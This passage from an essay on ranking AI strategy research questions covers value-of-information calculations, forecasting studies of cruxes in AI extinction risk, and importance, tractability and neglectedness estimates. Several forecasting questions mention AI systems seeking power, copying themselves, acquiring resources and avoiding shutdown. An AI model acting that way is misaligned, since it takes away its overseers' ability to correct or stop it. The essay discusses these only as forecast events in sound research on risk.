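The formulas compare only the options that somebody has listed, so omitting one can make research look more or less valuable than it is. Suppose the director overlooked a third option, a partial preparation that people could expand later, which yields 80 if progress is fast and 60 if it is slow. Its expected payoff is 68, compared with 52 for the better of the original two. Including it reduces the value of perfect information about question A from 30 to 14, and the value of the one-year study from 16.8 to 1.6. Other options increase the value of information. A gamble that yields 200 if progress is fast and loses 200 if it is slow would be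 a bad choice today, but adding it to the original two options raises the value of perfect information from 30 to 70.

One reply to this objection is to look for more options before valuing any question. In the example, thinking of the partial preparation improves the expected payoff by 16, almost as much as the original study would have, and it doesn't take a year. Fenwick and colleagues accept that no analysis can include unknown unknowns, and say this should make people more creative in building their models. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because nobody can tell when the list of options is complete. If a question's value falls sharply when one plausible option is added, it is too unreliable to decide a close ranking.

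There is no agreed scale for comparing a lower risk of war with a lower risk of losing control of AI. People also disagree about which outcomes are good. Barnett and Scher, for example, favour a worldwide halt to dangerous AI development, which others would count as a serious loss. Environmental researchers have a similar problem, since nature often has no market price. In *Economics of Prioritising Environmental Research*, Jeffrey and Pannell (2013) nevertheless prefer explicit estimates, because the usual expert ratings in their field leave out the scale of the benefits, the cost of the research and its chance of success.

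Disagreement about payoffs often matters less than it seems. If someone thinks that preparing for fast progress is worth 300 rather than 100, the value of a perfect answer to question A is still 30. People would prepare even without the answer, so it helps only if progress turns out to be slow, and the payoff in that case hasn't changed. It is sensible to repeat the calculation with each side's payoffs and see whether the questions change order. If they do, publishing both rankings is more honest than averaging them. SWOG's committee received its values both with and without treatment costs for much the same reason.

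Governments and AI companies react to one another, so a study can help one of them but make the overall outcome worse. The study of question A would report fast progress 44% of the time. If each such report led rival companies to rush, and the rush did 40 in harm to everyone, the expected harm would be 17.6, more than the study's value of 16.8. The negative values at SWOG seem to have arisen in a similar way, because the people acting on the results did not share the analysts' measure of benefit.

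An analyst can handle this roughly by picking the one or two actors most likely to move first, valuing the answer for them, and subtracting any harm that others' reactions would cause. The estimate will be crude, but asking who might react badly is useful in itself, and could lead a researcher to share a result privately rather than publish it. For agreements between several governments, most of the difficulty may be in estimating these reactions, so I would trust the sign of the estimate more than its size.

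**Ignored answers.** An official may never read the study, or may have already promised the opposite policy. It is easy to adjust for this by multiplying a question's value by the chance that someone will act on the study. If that chance is only 25% for question A, its value falls from 16.8 to 4.2. It also helps to involve the users early. Claxton and colleagues found that the people concerned had to be clear early on about which decision the research was for.

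If people ignore what researchers already know, more research may not be what is most needed. *Update to Trial Forge Guidance 2*, which covers ways of recruiting and keeping participants in medical trials, separates the value of adopting a method now from the value of studying it further. We can do the same for question A. Suppose that people are waiting, although preparing is better on present knowledge. Persuading them to prepare would be worth 52 − 46 = 6, with no new study. For some questions in AI strategy, persuading people to act on present knowledge may well be worth more than further research.

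Conceptual work can add new options to a decision. For example, a workable method of inspecting training runs, one possible answer to question B, could let governments sign an agreement that none of them would sign today. The formulas for the value of perfect information assume a fixed set of options, so they leave out this benefit. One can estimate the value of a new option separately by multiplying the chance of finding it by how much it would raise the expected payoff.

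But this doesn't work when researchers can't yet say what kind of option their work might produce, such as when they are trying to disentangle a confused question. The best defence of the method is a general one. Claxton argues in *Value of information analysis*, a set of slides for an American research funder, that no analysis can capture every aspect of value, and that funders make these assessments anyway, either implicitly or with explicit analysis. That is true, but an explicit number with nothing behind it is no better than a frank guess. This objection seems the hardest of the five to answer, and it is a good reason to judge early conceptual work separately instead of forcing a value onto it.

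### A short form

ACTA's *Pre trial VOI analyses to guide trial prioritisation and data collection*, a webinar announcement from an Australian clinical-trials group, gives the principle behind a version that needs no model. The expected gain from removing uncertainty is the chance of making the wrong decision multiplied by the loss if it is wrong. For a question in AI strategy, this becomes six steps:

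1. Name a decision, the person or body that will make it, and the date.
2. Write down the realistic options, including partial and reversible ones, and say which one the decision-maker would choose today.
3. Describe an answer that would make a different option better. If there isn't one, the question is worth nothing to this decision.
4. Estimate the chance that this answer is the true one.
5. Estimate how much the decision-maker would gain by switching.
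6. Multiply the two, then reduce the result for the chance that the study is wrong and the chance that nobody acts on it.

In question A, people would prepare if they had to decide with what they know today. If they knew that progress was going to be slow, which has a 60% chance, they would wait instead and gain 50, so the ceiling is again 0.6 × 50 = 30. A study that is right 80% of the time would correctly lead people to wait in 48% of cases, for a gain of 0.48 × 50 = 24. In another 8% of cases, it would lead them to wait when progress was going to be fast, and they would get 10 instead of 100, for a loss of 0.08 × 90 = 7.2. The net gain is 16.8, the same as in the full calculation.

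If a question bears on several decisions, the analyst can repeat the steps for the two or three most important decisions and add up the results, provided that the decisions are separate. Rough classes are good enough when nobody trusts exact numbers. For example, the chance of switching might be 5%, 20% or 50%, and the gain might be a tenth of the gain from a familiar reference question, about equal to it, or ten times as large. With hundreds of questions, it makes sense to apply the first three steps to all of them and estimate numbers only for those that remain.

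## Importance as the power to change forecasts

Estimating the value of information starts with naming a decision that the answer could affect, and for many questions in AI strategy nobody can do that. A researcher may be sure it matters whether advanced AI systems tend to seek power, yet be unable to list the options that depend on the answer or say what each is worth. The alternative is to choose a final outcome that people care about, such as AI causing human extinction, and ask how much each possible answer would change a forecast of it.

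A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on a larger question. The Forecasting Research Institute has built a measure of cruxes and tried it on AI risk. The measure weights each change of view by its probability, so an event that would greatly change a forecaster's view usually scores low if she thinks it almost impossible.

### From interviews to 75 questions

The institute's main attempt ran from May 2022 to October 2023. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters, who are generalists with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Thirteen of the experts thought there was a more than 10% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as a world population below 5,000.

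Each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewee gave a probability of extinction, then thought of events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by about 2030 and would raise that probability a lot. She chose the best one and gave a new probability of extinction if that event happened. Then she repeated the exercise for two later dates. The result is a conditional tree, a branching set of forecasting questions that shows how each possible answer would change the forecast of the final outcome. The team offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

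Most of the ideas were too vague to settle later. One expert suggested asking about the development of "advanced, planning, strategically-aware AI", a category the researcher Joe Carlsmith had defined. The team turned this into a question about whether Carlsmith would say by 2030 that he was at least 90% confident such a system existed. They wrote 75 questions this way and adjusted the thresholds so that neither answer was close to certain.

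Eight skilled forecasters, seven of them official superforecasters, then spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions. The team used these quick judgements, along with guesses from five colleagues who stood in for worried experts, to shorten the list. The forecasters spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question, estimating how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened.

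Altogether they rated 13 questions from the interviews and 10 popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold Markets, two websites where anyone can forecast. Eleven experts who worried about AI risk also rated three or six questions each.

### The formula and a worked example

Call the final outcome U and the crux event c. McCaslin and colleagues measure the size of a change of view with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If a forecast moves from q to p, the divergence is:

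KL(p ‖ q) = p × ln(p / q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

The value of information (VOI) is the average divergence over the two possible answers, weighted by their probabilities:

VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U|c) ‖ P(U)) + P(¬c) × KL(P(U|¬c) ‖ P(U))

Here ¬c means that the event doesn't happen. The most informative thing anyone could learn is whether U itself will happen. That is worth the entropy of U, a measure of how uncertain the forecaster is:

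Maximum VOI = −P(U) × ln P(U) − (1 − P(U)) × ln(1 − P(U))

The percentage of maximum value of information is the first quantity divided by the second, times 100. The choice of logarithm doesn't affect it.

The percentage matters because people who start with very low forecasts can't expect them to change much in absolute terms. Someone who puts the probability of extinction at one in a million can think there is at most a one-in-a-thousand chance that they will ever raise that forecast to 0.1%. If the chance were higher, the average of their possible future forecasts would be above their present one.

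To illustrate the calculation, consider one forecaster's answers to a question about whether, by 2030, AI systems would be preventing large numbers of people from using their money, voting, moving freely, getting online, or obtaining certain housing or jobs. The forecaster gave a 0.1% probability of extinction, a 0.5% probability of the event, and a 10% probability of extinction if the event happened.

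1. Extinction if the event doesn't happen must then have a probability of (0.001 − 0.005 × 0.1) / 0.995, or about 0.05%.
2. If the event happens, the forecast moves from 0.1% to 10%, a divergence of 0.3666.
3. If it doesn't, the forecast moves from 0.1% to 0.05%, a divergence of about 0.00015.
4. The VOI is 0.005 × 0.3666 + 0.995 × 0.00015 = 0.00198.
5. The maximum, the entropy of a 0.1% forecast, is 0.00791.
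6. The question therefore reaches 25% of the maximum.

More than nine-tenths of that value comes from an event to which the forecaster gave one chance in 200.

The forecast-based measure is a special case of the decision-based one in which only accuracy matters. It applies to a person whose only decision is which probability to announce, and whose payoff is the logarithm of the probability she gave to whatever happens. For her, the maximum is the expected value of perfect information, and the VOI of a crux is the value of learning its answer for certain.

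The first step of the example assumes that a person's forecasts are consistent, but in the survey they often weren't. Some forecasters at first gave answers implying that the event and extinction together were more likely than extinction alone, and were asked to revise them. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* instead treats inconsistency as a sign that a crux was informative. In its example, a person starts at 10%, thinks through one crux, and finds that their conditional forecasts combine to 13%. That approach seems useful in an interview, but in a ranking it could give high scores to questions that people answered carelessly.

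### What the forecasters found informative

Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). For questions due later, the ratio was 11, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = .10). Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten popular ones. The highest-scoring question reached 6.34% of the maximum.

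The table gives the average percentage of the maximum for seven of the questions.

| Event | By | Eight forecasters | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world's response does little | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI systems keep many people from money, voting, travel or the internet | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
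| Developers shut down a costly AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts think extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible and cheap | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| No AI system is both highly capable and apparently aligned | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| AI matches human intelligence (a popular question) | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |

The order of the individual questions is much less reliable than the comparison between the two sets. No difference between any two questions was statistically significant after the team corrected for the number of comparisons. The forecaster in the worked example accounts for most of the 3.55% in the second row, and without that person the average would be about 0.5%. McCaslin and colleagues kept such extreme answers because, in a sample of eight, one unusual person may represent a real school of thought. That is reasonable, but adding or removing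 one forecaster could reorder the list.

The popular questions were also a weak comparison. People on forecasting websites often pick questions that interest them for their own sake, and McCaslin and colleagues say it is unsurprising that a deliberate search for informative questions did better. Most of the interview questions had also passed a filter based partly on scores from the same eight forecasters, while the team chose the comparison questions mainly for their popularity. The team picked two of the interview questions at random from those that both the forecasters and the experts' stand-ins had ranked in the bottom half of the original 75. These scored 0.02% and 0.26%, not far from the popular questions' average of 0.12%. Two questions are too few to be sure, but the filter may have contributed as much as the interviews. In a fairer test, experts would list questions without building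 a tree, and the list would go through the same filter.

The filter was unreliable. It eliminated a question that the team brought back for a later survey and that eventually ranked first. One of the two questions picked at random from the bottom half ranked second among the worried experts' questions for 2030.

The forecasters also rated all 16 combinations of answers to four leading questions, since one answer can make another less informative. If all four events happened, their average forecast of extinction would rise to 10.7 times its earlier level, and if none did, it would fall to 0.3 times that level. Seven forecasters took part in this survey, in early 2024, and two of them had roughly quadrupled their forecasts of extinction since July 2023, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. Events in those months or the exercise itself may have changed their minds, and in either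 case ratings from a single sitting may not last.

McCaslin and colleagues add further cautions. The eight forecasters gave extinction an average probability of 0.25%, and people find it hard to judge how such a small number should change. Most evidence that people can forecast well comes from forecasts up to two years ahead, while these questions extend to 2100. Nobody knows how accurate conditional forecasts are. All the raters were either worried experts or sceptical forecasters, so the study can't separate the effect of expertise from that of worry.

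The method also takes a lot of work, and experts were much less willing to rate questions than to suggest them. McCaslin and colleagues expect that writing only one or two questions per interview would usually be better.

### Cruxes between people who disagree

The table shows that a question can matter much more to one group than to another, which is a problem for anyone who wants a single ranking. The worried experts' best question, on whether capable and aligned AI would exist by 2070, had little effect on the forecasters' estimates. On average, the forecasters became slightly *less* worried when they imagined that no such system existed, perhaps because they took it to mean there would be no very capable AI at all.

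Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, looked for cruxes that would bring two such groups closer together. In April and May 2023 they recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The final outcome this time was "existential catastrophe", which included a permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. Over eight weeks the participants read, argued online and held video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

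Researchers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The team picked the most promising 33 for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts that took about an hour. It scored the cruxes partly by "value of discrimination", which compares two people's present disagreement with the disagreement they should expect once they know the answer.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would worry more if this happened, and the concerned group would worry less if it didn't, because several more years would have passed without anyone finding such abilities. But the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

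The discussions didn't close the gap either. The sceptics' median forecast of catastrophe went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three attributed the change to that spring's policy response to AI rather than anything the sceptics had said. This isn't so unusual when opponents work together. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participating scholars reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no change, and about 41% said it was complicated.

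Answering a crux brings two people's forecasts together when they agree on what each answer would mean but expect different answers. The concerned group and the sceptics mostly had different cruxes. The concerned group wanted to know about alignment research, and the sceptics about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. A single question can still resolve a large disagreement, since two people who differ only about whether an event will happen would agree completely once they knew. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggests that no single question is likely to do this, because if one could, people would already disagree less, but that doesn't follow in general.

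Longer-term expectations seem to explain more of the disagreement. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. A funder who wants to reduce this disagreement might do better to fund research on what happens between those two stages than another forecast of near-term economic effects, which neither group found very informative.

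Some disagreements contain no forecasting question. *Why They Disagree*, an INSEAD working paper on podcast debates about AI risk, sorts the disputed premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Sorting cruxes this way before scoring them would help, because an event that resolves in 2030 can settle a factual dispute but may not settle a moral one.

### Automation and early results

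Language models could reduce the labour. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* reports a contest at a forecasting conference in 2023. Half the room wrote cruxes for hard questions, such as the share of married couples worldwide who would be same-sex in 2050. The other half rated the cruxes without knowing which came from a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task. On average, the raters found the model's cruxes more informative than the human ones. But the contest was very small, as the essay stresses, and its human contestants weren't experts being interviewed, so it is weak evidence that a model could replace the 24 interviews.

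In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues tested language models as assistants to scientists on opposite sides of a dispute. The models organised information, structured the debate and proposed experiments.

Most of the cruxes in the disagreement study resolve in 2030, but a 2022 tournament by the same institute already offers some evidence about the forecasters. Its superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and its experts in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in 2025. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary source, a follow-up in September 2025 found that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to AI benchmark results that then occurred.

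These errors affect the measure because the probability of each event is one of its inputs. If forecasters expect AI to reach a milestone later than it does, they will misjudge the value of the question about it. But the errors don't show who is right about extinction. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about near-term AI but disagreed about the long-term risk.

### When forecasts and decisions come apart

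*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* requires an early-warning indicator to be a real precursor of the catastrophe and to imply something people can do. The forecast-based measure tests only whether forecasters believe the indicator is a real precursor.

Suppose a government can buy safeguards that cost 1 and would prevent a catastrophe that costs 100. It should buy them if the chance of catastrophe without them is above 1%. One official puts the chance at 20% and thinks the answer to a question is equally likely to move her estimate to 35% or 5%. That question reaches 15.5% of the maximum, more than any average in the table. But she would buy the safeguards in both cases, so the answer would not change her decision.

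Another official starts with a forecast of exactly 1% and expects an answer that will move it to 1.2% or 0.8%. His question has only 0.4% of the maximum power to change the forecast. But he would buy the safeguards at 1.2% and not at 0.8%, so the answer saves him 0.1 on average, about a tenth of what perfect foresight would save. A question such as which of two equally expensive locks is harder to pick can settle a decision without changing the forecast at all.

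A conditional forecast also reflects both what an event reveals about a risk and how people respond to it. The worried experts thought extinction more likely if AI systems had already shut many people out of ordinary life. Will Aldred, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, objected that such an event could frighten governments into acting and so reduce the risk. If the two effects cancelled out, the forecast wouldn't change and the question would score zero, even though governments would badly need to know the answer.

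Many of the high-scoring questions are also about events to watch for rather than topics to study. A researcher can't find out this year whether AI will kill a million people by 2050, but can refine the probability. In an extreme case, Rosenberg and colleagues found that one highly informative crux for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds about AI risk. That may be an excellent predictor, but it gives a researcher little to investigate. To rank research questions, someone has to replace each event with a question that a person could work on now, then estimate how far a realistic study would move the forecast.

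The two measures can give different results, as the example of the invented institute shows. Suppose the director puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. For question A, suppose she thinks progress is 40% likely to be fast, and that the chance of catastrophe would be 16% if it were fast and 6% if it were slow. Question A then scores 4% of the maximum. For question B, suppose a good method of inspection is as likely to exist as not, and that the chance of catastrophe would be 8% if one exists and 12% if not. Question B then scores only 0.7% of the maximum.

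B was ahead on the decision-based figures. Its value came largely from an agreement that governments could sign if inspection worked, and the forecast-based measure does not weight a change more heavily because somebody can bring it about. Since the director can name decisions for both questions, she should keep B ahead and use A's high score as a reason to look for decisions she has missed.

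## Estimating tractability and neglectedness

The director's figures put question B ahead of question A, but she has assumed that a year's work on either is certain to produce a usable study. To drop that assumption, she has to estimate tractability, which depends partly on how many people already work on each question.

### Progress for a stated amount of work

A tractability rating means little unless it specifies an amount of work and a date. The amount of work can change which of two questions is more tractable. For example, if public documents contain most of what anyone can learn about one question, one researcher-year might give a 30% chance of a useful answer, and ten researcher-years 40%. If another question requires interviews with officials in six countries, one researcher-year might give a 5% chance, and ten 60%. The first question would be more tractable for a lone researcher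 and the second for an institute with a team of ten, so averaging their ratings would help neither.

Tractability also depends on the deadline. No number of staff can find out by next year whether AI companies will keep their current safety promises for three years. The survey by O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues specified both a budget and a period, $10 million over two years.

### Three ratios that multiply

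The charity evaluator GiveWell was choosing between areas of American policy in 2014 when it set out three criteria, in GiveWell's *Narrowing down U.S. policy areas*: importance, tractability and crowdedness. The project behind that post became the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Later versions replace crowdedness with its opposite, neglectedness. Pablo (2022), in a wiki entry on the framework, credits the quantitative version to Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, in late 2014. Applied to a research question, it reads:

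good done per extra researcher = (good done / % of the question answered) × (% of the question answered / % increase in work) × (% increase in work / extra researcher)

The first ratio is importance, the second is tractability, and the third is neglectedness. Multiplying them cancels the units in the middle and leaves the good that one more researcher would do.

Suppose a full answer is worth 1,000 units and each doubling of effort brings 10% of it, or 100 units. If 20 people already work on the question, one more brings:

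100 × log₂(21 / 20) = 7.0 units

If 200 people already work on it, one more brings:

100 × log₂(201 / 200) = 0.72 units

Multiplying the three ratios directly gives estimates that are about 30% too low. Adding one researcher to 20 is a 5% increase. Each 1% increase answers 0.1% of the question, and each percent answered is worth 10 units, so the added researcher is worth 5 units. The same calculation for 200 researchers gives 0.5. Both results are too low because multiplying the ratios spreads the gain from a doubling evenly, while more of the gain comes early in the doubling. Since the error is nearly the same for both, it doesn't affect their order.

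80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns the ratios into scores that people can add. Two points represent a factor of ten, so a problem with ten full-time staff gets 10 points for neglectedness and one with 100 gets 8. A problem gets 6 points for solvability if doubling the effort would solve 10% of it, and 4 if doubling the effort would solve 1%. 80,000 Hours treats a difference of three points or less in the total, a factor of up to about 32, as something of a close call. By that standard, the tenfold gap between 7.0 and 0.72 would not settle which question to study. Researchers may be able to use the scores to identify the best and worst questions on a long list, but they can't use them to rank the ones in between.

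### The case for logarithmic returns

The drop from 7.0 to 0.72 depends on the assumption that returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of work on a question brings the same gain.

Cotton-Barratt argues that each doubling of the work done in a field yields roughly the same benefit. Suppose a field contains many separate problems, whose difficulty ranges from weeks of work to centuries. Suppose also that about as many problems take one to ten months as take ten to 100, and that hard problems are no more valuable than easy ones. If researchers start with the easiest, each new group of problems takes ten times as much work as the group before and yields roughly the same benefit. Each tenfold increase in work therefore adds a similar benefit, and so does each doubling.

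Researchers don't know in advance which problems are easy, but this matters less than one might expect. Cotton-Barratt also tried a spreadsheet model in which people work on 200 problems at once, each 5% harder than the last. Doubling the total work from 1,000 units to 2,000 cut the value of further work by a factor of 1.9, close to the predicted 2. With only 100 problems, the factor was about 1.4, because work became concentrated on a shrinking set of remaining problems.

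The history of science offers some evidence for logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that first-rate discoveries came at a steady rate while the resources spent on science grew exponentially, as logarithmic returns would predict. Approvals of new drugs in the US have also stayed roughly steady while spending on research grew exponentially, although a shortage of easy discoveries may not be the whole reason. Both examples come from huge fields, and a field of a few hundred people could behave differently.

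Returns to additional researchers may diminish more slowly in young fields than in mature ones. Cotton-Barratt mentions a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with the total number of contributors. In mature fields, the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total, but in young fields it grew with the square root. Nobody knows how well such counts measure progress. If progress in AI strategy does follow a square root, going from 20 researchers to 200 reduces the value of adding another by a factor of about three, rather than the ten implied by logarithmic returns, and neglectedness should count for less than the standard formula implies.

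### Questions with no partial answer

An inspection method that a developer can fool may be useless to a government. Cotton-Barratt imagines that a question like this stays unanswered until the total work on it reaches some unknown threshold, and is then answered completely.

Suppose the threshold is somewhere between one and 64 researcher-years, and each of the six doublings in that range is equally likely to contain it. Each doubling has a one-in-six chance of producing an answer. If eight researcher-years pass without success, three doublings remain, each with a one-in-three chance, and the chance of an answer in the ninth year is about 5.7%. Expected returns are logarithmic even though the actual result is all or nothing. A large funder with dozens of such projects can rely on the average, but an institute with one researcher will probably get nothing for the year's work.

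The calculation goes wrong when people know more about the threshold. If a survey of officials takes two researcher-years, the first year alone produces nothing. If a slow method is sure to work after 100 researcher-years, the chance of an answer jumps at that point. Splitting the question into smaller ones may not help, because one of them can require nearly all the work.

Other work must be done in sequence. A study might need three rounds of inspection trials, each taking four months and designed from the results of the last. Twenty people would finish it no sooner than five people would, so doubling the team would add almost nothing to what gets done before the deadline, while doubling the time might add a good deal.

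### Dividing effort between questions

A funder with several researchers can spread them over several questions. Let wᵢ be the gain from doubling the work on question i, which is the importance of the question multiplied by the share of the answer that a doubling brings. If the questions are equally tractable, the weights simply reflect importance. Let xᵢ be the total work on the question. With logarithmic returns, the funder wants to choose the amounts that make this sum as large as possible:

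w₁ log₂ x₁ + w₂ log₂ x₂ + w₃ log₂ x₃

A little more effort on question i brings a gain proportional to wᵢ / xᵢ, its weight divided by the effort already allocated to it. If one question has a higher ratio than another, moving some effort to it from the other raises the total gain. The best division therefore makes all the ratios equal, so effort is proportional to weight. With weights of 6, 3 and 1, ten researcher-years divide into 6, 3 and 1.

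Small mistakes in dividing researcher time reduce the gain only slightly, so a funder who has the weights roughly right doesn't need to make them more precise. Compared with a starting point of one researcher-year on each question, the best division gains 20.3 units. A division of 5, 4 and 1 years gains 19.9, and an equal split of three and a third years each gains 17.4.

The rule applies to the total work on each question, including what others have already done. If others have put 12 researcher-years into the question with weight 6 and one year into each of the other two, the ideal totals for all 24 years are 14.4, 7.2 and 2.4. The funder should then add 2.4 years to the most important question, 6.2 to the next and 1.4 to the least important.

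Cotton-Barratt conjectured much the same rule for problems with known benefits but unknown difficulty. The rule depends on how quickly returns diminish. If returns grow with the square root of effort, effort should be proportional to the *square* of the weight, and the ten years divide into 7.8, 2.0 and 0.2. According to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, Open Philanthropy assumes logarithmic returns by default, under which each 1% increase in spending lowers the value of the next dollar by 1%, but for GiveWell's grants it used a curve on which the drop is only 0.375%. On that curve, the question with weight 6 would get 8.6 of the ten years.

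The rule also fails when a question needs a minimum amount of work. If the question with weight 1 needs two researcher-years before it yields anything, giving it one year is a waste, and the funder should choose between two and none.

### Ways to estimate tractability

To estimate a project's chance of success, an institute can start with its own record. If eight of its last 20 year-long projects answered their question on time, 40% is a sensible first guess for the next one. Published papers are a worse sample, because failed projects rarely become papers. Cotton-Barratt adds that research questions are one-off problems. Answering one hard question is a much weaker guide to the next than proofreading one page is to how long the next page will take.

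A pilot study gives evidence about the question itself. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* describes a similar process for choosing areas to fund. Staff first interview experts and read background material. If an area looks promising, they write a full literature review and sometimes make exploratory grants before committing for several years. A researcher could do the same for a single question in a month.

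A pilot can mislead because it tends to cover the easy part of a question. Suppose a question is equally likely to be easy, with an 80% chance of an answer within a year, or hard, with a 20% chance. A month's pilot goes well 90% of the time if the question is easy and 50% of the time if it is hard. A good pilot then raises the chance of an answer within a year from 50% to 59%, and a bad one lowers it to 30%. A good pilot should therefore reassure the institute only slightly, and starting with the part most likely to fail would make the pilot more informative.

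Forecasts of milestones are useful when there is no record and no time for a pilot. The institute writes down what would count as a result and asks several people how likely the project is to produce it by a certain date. It should also ask how likely the same result is without the project. If the answers are 60% and 50%, the project adds only ten percentage points. The institute can check these forecasts later, which it can't do with a rating of "fairly tractable". People are likely to be too hopeful about their own proposals, so at least some of the forecasters should have nothing to gain.

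When nobody has any real evidence, a formula from Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, at least forces the guess into the open. The user picks a multiple of the resources spent so far and the probability p that this much would be enough. The value of an extra dollar is then roughly:

(annual benefit of a solution / annual spending) × p / ln(multiple)

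The three factors of the framework reappear here, although he wasn't trying to reproduce them. In his example, nuclear fusion research receives $5 billion a year, success would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and there is a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times what has been spent so far. This gives about $22 of benefit per dollar, mostly from having fusion sooner. If reaching a 50% chance took 10,000 times as much, the estimate would only fall to $11.

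Cotton-Barratt infers from this that tractability may matter less than the other two factors, provided the problem is solvable and might be easy. Coefficient Giving also now puts somewhat less weight on tractability than it did ten years ago, and much more on importance, because causes that look hopeless in their second year can become tractable by their fifth. It cites the campaign to allow more house-building in American cities, which later won major reforms.

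Both arguments are weaker for someone ranking research questions. Causes such as cancer and asteroid detection can differ in importance by a factor of thousands, so misjudging tractability by a factor of two or three has little effect on their ranking. Questions on an AI strategy shortlist have already been filtered for importance and may differ by only a factor of two or three, so tractability can easily decide their order. Someone with a one-year project also can't wait until year five.

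Tractability is the hardest of the three factors to judge. Oehlsen (2024) reports in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* that many of the causes Open Philanthropy considered fell in a vague middle range. GiveWell sorted causes into only three classes: those where a window of opportunity was opening, crowded ones stuck in a stalemate, and everything else. For questions in AI strategy, the evidence probably supports no more detail than three or four classes, with a probability for each.

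### Counting existing work

Neglectedness looks easier, since it concerns the present, but the count depends heavily on what people include.

In 2022 the machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks co-wrote a post that gave 12 areas of AI safety one to three dots each for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Five of the 12 show how much the ratings varied:

| Area | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
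|---|---|---|---|
| Honest AI (models that assert only what they hold to be true) | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Machine learning for defence against cyberattacks | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Cooperative AI (systems that work well with people and other AIs) | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to cause mistakes) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Transparency (understanding how models work inside) | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Nine of the 12 areas got full marks for importance, so neglectedness accounted for most of the difference between them. Some of the neglectedness ratings had little evidence behind them. For cyber-defence, the only comment was that security researchers lacked computing power, which doesn't show how many of them there were. For cooperative AI, the comment was that few researchers worked on it. A reader replied that in 2020 alone Google Scholar had indexed nearly 10,000 papers on multi-agent reinforcement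 learning, in which several AI systems learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Whether cooperative AI was neglected depended on how many of those papers were relevant to the risks Hendrycks had in mind, and neither side had counted them.

Papers are the easiest thing to count, but they appear months or years after the work, and they leave out work that governments and companies don't publish. Citations have similar faults. The 2022 post used them to compare two areas: the most cited paper on detecting anomalies had a little over 1,000 citations, and one on adversarial robustness had more than 10,000. The difference may reflect how old and fashionable the topics are as much as how many people now work on them.

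Counts of people are closer to the quantity in the formula. McAleese's 2025 estimate is 1,100 full-time equivalents in AI safety, about 600 of them in technical work, but these totals aren't broken down by research question. If he missed half the people working on each question, every question would be half as neglected as it seemed and the ranking would stay the same. An uneven undercount could change the ranking. This is likely because people in ministries and companies are harder to find than people at research institutes with staff pages.

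Spending figures capture work that pays for equipment and contractors. To estimate how neglected lead poisoning was, Oehlsen tried to count only "relevant" spending, meaning money that went through channels a philanthropist might also use. The total, which excluded private investment and basic research on how lead does harm, came to $10–15 million a year. Where no totals existed, staff often made rough estimates from public data and conversations with other funders. Such figures can go out of date quickly. Coefficient Giving's own lead fund spent $42 million in its first year, which began in 2024, more than tripling the previous rate.

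If the counts disagree, 80,000 Hours suggests using the one that makes the problem look most crowded, because that count probably covers most of the resources. It also assumes that at least $1 million a year goes to any problem until a thorough search shows otherwise. This assumption suits global problems better than narrow research questions, many of which have nobody working on them.

All these counts miss work that helps unintentionally. Most progress against ageing, for instance, probably comes from general biomedical research, not from the few institutes that study ageing directly. Question B may be similar, since chip companies improve hardware security for commercial reasons and inspectors could use the results. 80,000 Hours counts only direct work and lowers its tractability estimate where indirect work has already tried the promising approaches. Counting indirect work too would also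 be fine, as long as the tractability estimate then refers to doubling that larger total.

### The order of A and B changes

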